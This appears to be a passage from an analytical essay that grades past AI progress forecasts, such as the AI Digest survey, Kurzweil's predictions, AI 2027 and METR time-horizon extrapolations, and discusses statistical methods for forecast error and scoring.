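The best record for a single year comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some of the 421 participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high and others too low. The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3 model.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
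|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
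| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.63% |

About half of the revenue error, on a logarithmic scale, came from an outdated starting figure. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but the companies' actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. On RE-Bench, some participants forecast average scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

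The half of participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Good one-year forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore little help in choosing between long and short timelines.

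The direction of a forecaster's error can also change from year to year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering soon looked much too conservative. Lowering them to correct for the 2025 benchmark error would have made them even less accurate.

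### Forecasts that were too fast or too sure

Ray Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the ones in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they rated only about 42% true or mostly true. A later group of volunteers gave that rating to about a quarter of the book's predictions for 2019. Kurzweil had, for example, expected people to produce most text by dictating to a computer by 2009. He had a long record of hardware improvements, but he could not infer from it how people would use the hardware.

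*2025 in AI predictions* includes several shorter forecasts that failed. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous open question in mathematics) that year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

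Daniel Kokotajlo's record is better. In 2021 he described the following five years in *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises how much he got right. Some events happened sooner than he predicted. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so the assessment is not independent.

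The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts the overall pace of real progress at about 65% of the scenario's. By this measure, if a change that takes six months in the scenario takes nine in reality, progress is running at 67% of the predicted pace.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. The authors expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a curve they originally published,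 which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Giving each category equal weight produces 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. That seems reasonable, and they deserve credit for choosing figures that make their own record look worse.

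*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario in August and raised the pace to roughly 70–90%. It also identified clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, the leading companies' security was weaker than in the scenario, and a survey showed no growth in public concern. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted a score of only 17% for how much AI speeds up research software. One of the scenario's authors replied that the score was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than because growth since then had been slow.

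The scenario was also faster than some of its authors' forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group's modelling later moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Readers who took the title as a prediction would therefore have been too confident, but not every month by which reality lags the scenario is an error in their forecasts.

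### A full working day by mid-2026

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* and predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour workdays by mid-2026. He did not specify a success rate, so whether the prediction was correct depends on which rate a reader assumes.

| Measure | Evidence | Met by mid-2026? |
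|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February | Yes |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | About 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | No |
| OpenAI's own tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% success without help, as late as October | No |

The first result is fairly secure. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.6 might have fallen just short of eight hours, but Mythos would still have exceeded that.

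At 80% success, the forecast missed by one doubling, or about four months at the recent rate. GPT-6 Astra may have closed that gap by September.

This case also lets us compare linear and compounding forecasts directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes that August. A straight line through those two values reaches eight hours in about May 2027. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's value reaches it in late August 2026, and doubling every four months reaches it in March 2026. Even the seven-month doubling, METR's long-run trend, was too slow, and the straight line was late by more than a year.

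Progress has been faster still on large programming tasks whose results a computer can easily check. In July 2026 Clark reported AI systems completing programming tasks that take a week. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on such work are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be about four times as long. He puts horizons on AI companies' internal tasks at a half or a third of METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam's 33-fold estimate. On this evidence, a forecast of "a full day's work" could have come true months early or still be years away, depending on the type of task.

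### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

AI 2027 came with a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that this superexponential form determined the result far more than the data did.

As a simplified example, suppose the target is a time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and the horizon's first doubling takes four months. If each later doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

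| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 52 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

With steady doubling, starting from one second instead of 15 minutes, a 900-fold difference, delays the milestone by more than three years. On the superexponential curve, the delay is only about seven months, because any number of doublings fits within 40 months. The date forecast from that curve therefore depends little on the estimate of present abilities.

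Titotal also objected to the later part of the curve. With the model's median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, even without AI helping with the research. Developers could add little compute or data in that time, and titotal saw no other cause for such a jump. A person learns new skills during a much longer project, but a model might need retraining.

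One argument for a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, is that longer projects may need few additional skills. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, whereas someone who can work unsupervised for a day may not manage a week. Also, if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some date, which can't happen with steady doubling. These are good reasons to consider a superexponential curve, but they don't determine how quickly the doubling time should shrink.

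Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal for the critique, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes titotal had found and promised to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen settings was a reason to distrust the forecast, but he did not think anyone could forecast AGI from simple trends alone. He added that the modelling had changed both his and Kokotajlo's views, so they had not just built it to match their existing beliefs.

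By August 2026 the group had accepted much of the point about the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that disagreements about the superexponential form "can lead to vastly different predictions". The authors now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

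Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, an Automated Coder would be 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away.

The new method depends less on the shape of the curve and more on the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for that uplift was 1.04x, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4x. The formula gives 44 months with the lower figure and 13 with the higher one. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave nearly the same date. But the group admits it may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed its members' existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

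A poorly supported model can still give a roughly correct date. The group's November forecasts moved back towards 2027, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Some sceptics have also changed their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the use of METR's trend to support short timelines, but its author added a note in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!"

### Multiplying many probabilities

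A very low probability can be as overconfident as an early date. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split the question into ten steps and estimated the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
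| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is 0.4%. The first five steps alone give 1.1%, so the estimate would be very low even if nothing interrupted progress. The step on running costs reduces it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that step on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's estimate.

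Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raised the usual objection that multiplying a long chain of probabilities almost always gives a tiny number. They accepted that their method made low odds likely, and said it would be unfair if it left out other routes to the same result or failed to adjust each probability for the success of earlier steps. They believed they had avoided both mistakes. In their estimates, for example, success at the early steps makes war and regulation more likely but also speeds up the building of chip factories.

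The second mistake can make a forecast far too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, the same as the paper's result. But the actual chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, because each success makes the others more likely. After the first step succeeds, the chance of the second is 82%, and after two successes the chance of the third is 92%. People find it hard to make such adjustments ten times in a row, though this doesn't prove that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the mistake.

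Their result also makes almost no allowance for the framework being wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is wrong, and the probability in that case is 30%, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. The judges of the contest they wrote the paper for had given probabilities of about 10% to 45%.

The milestone is also demanding. An AI that could automate AI research but was expensive to run or had no robot body would not meet it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" over the period. Their low estimate is therefore much weaker evidence against the automation of research than against the automation of all work.

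### Why errors grow with distance

Too few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates to show how large the errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts for 53 other technologies, including transistors, solar panels and chemicals. Starting from each past date in the cost records, they extended the average yearly change of the previous five years by up to 20 years, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

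In their random walk with drift, each year's logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock of typical size K. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The formula needs m to be greater than 3.

The first τ in the expression comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m noisy changes has an expected squared error of K²/m, and projecting that average forward τ years multiplies its error by τ and its squared error by τ². The fraction at the front corrects for having to estimate K from the same short record. The square root of the expression gives the typical error in units of K.

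| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

For example, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives (32/30) × (17 + 17²/33) = 27.5. The typical error is the square root of this times K, or about 0.79. The central forecast is a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm of the price, to 18% of its 2013 level. For the price not to fall, the error would have to be more than twice its typical size, which has a probability of just under 2%.

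They actually reported about 5%, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Ignoring this made the predicted squared errors about half the observed ones, so the typical errors in the table are also too small by a factor of roughly 1.4.

Technologies that improve faster also have noisier records. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, where K is the noise and μ is the yearly rate of improvement on the natural-log scale. If the time horizon followed the same pattern, a doubling time of seven months (μ = 1.19) would go with a K of about 0.92. With seven yearly changes on record, the typical error three years ahead would be 2.3 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of ten in the horizon. Dividing by μ converts this to an error of only about two years in the date when a given horizon is reached, or nearly three after allowing for runs of good and bad years. The analogy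 is rough because the data are costs and none of the 53 technologies improved that fast.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they could test well. This favours using METR's full series over the steeper trend since 2024, but only if the underlying rate is stable. So far in 2026, progress has been faster than the seven-month doubling time implies. If reasoning models permanently changed the rate, the older data are misleading.

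Their results may also make trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to drop. Even among the rest, progress over long periods was slightly slower than forecast. Relying on experts was not safe either, since for decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

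A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, under which cost falls as cumulative production grows. When production grows steadily, the two methods give similar forecasts, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. AI forecasters face the same problem when choosing between a trend over time and a trend over compute.

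### Making forecasts that can be scored

Most of the errors above would have done less harm if the forecasters had published wider ranges. Lifland did this in 2025. The AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. His colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment that month, lowering their model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%.

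A forecast range based on a single curve doesn't account for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* fits METR's data with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, an upward-bending curve, and two straight lines joined in early 2024. The upward-bending curve fits much better than the single line, but more flexible curves usually fit past data better, so a good fit alone is a poor reason to choose one. Farmer and Lafond's method is a stricter test because it hides the later data and checks which rule would have predicted them. Publishing forecasts from three curve shapes would have shown readers in advance that Schrittwieser's milestone could fall anywhere from March 2026 to May 2027.

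The threshold also needs to be specific enough that people with opposing views would agree on whether AI had reached it. Schrittwieser's eight-hour threshold, for example, needed a success rate and a set of tasks. Anthropic's forecast from March 2025 is harder to score. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI systems are much better at some parts of a scientist's job than at others, so people who believed the forecast and people who doubted it could both claim to have been right.

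Counting hits is a poor way to score forecasts. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Without stated probabilities, this could be an excellent record if the predictions were bold or a bad one if they were safe.

Stating forecasts as probabilities solves this problem. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. McLau's 60% for a Millennium Prize problem scored 0.36. Redwood's author gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance, so he will score 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true. Anthropic wrote only "we expect", so nobody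 can score its forecast this way.
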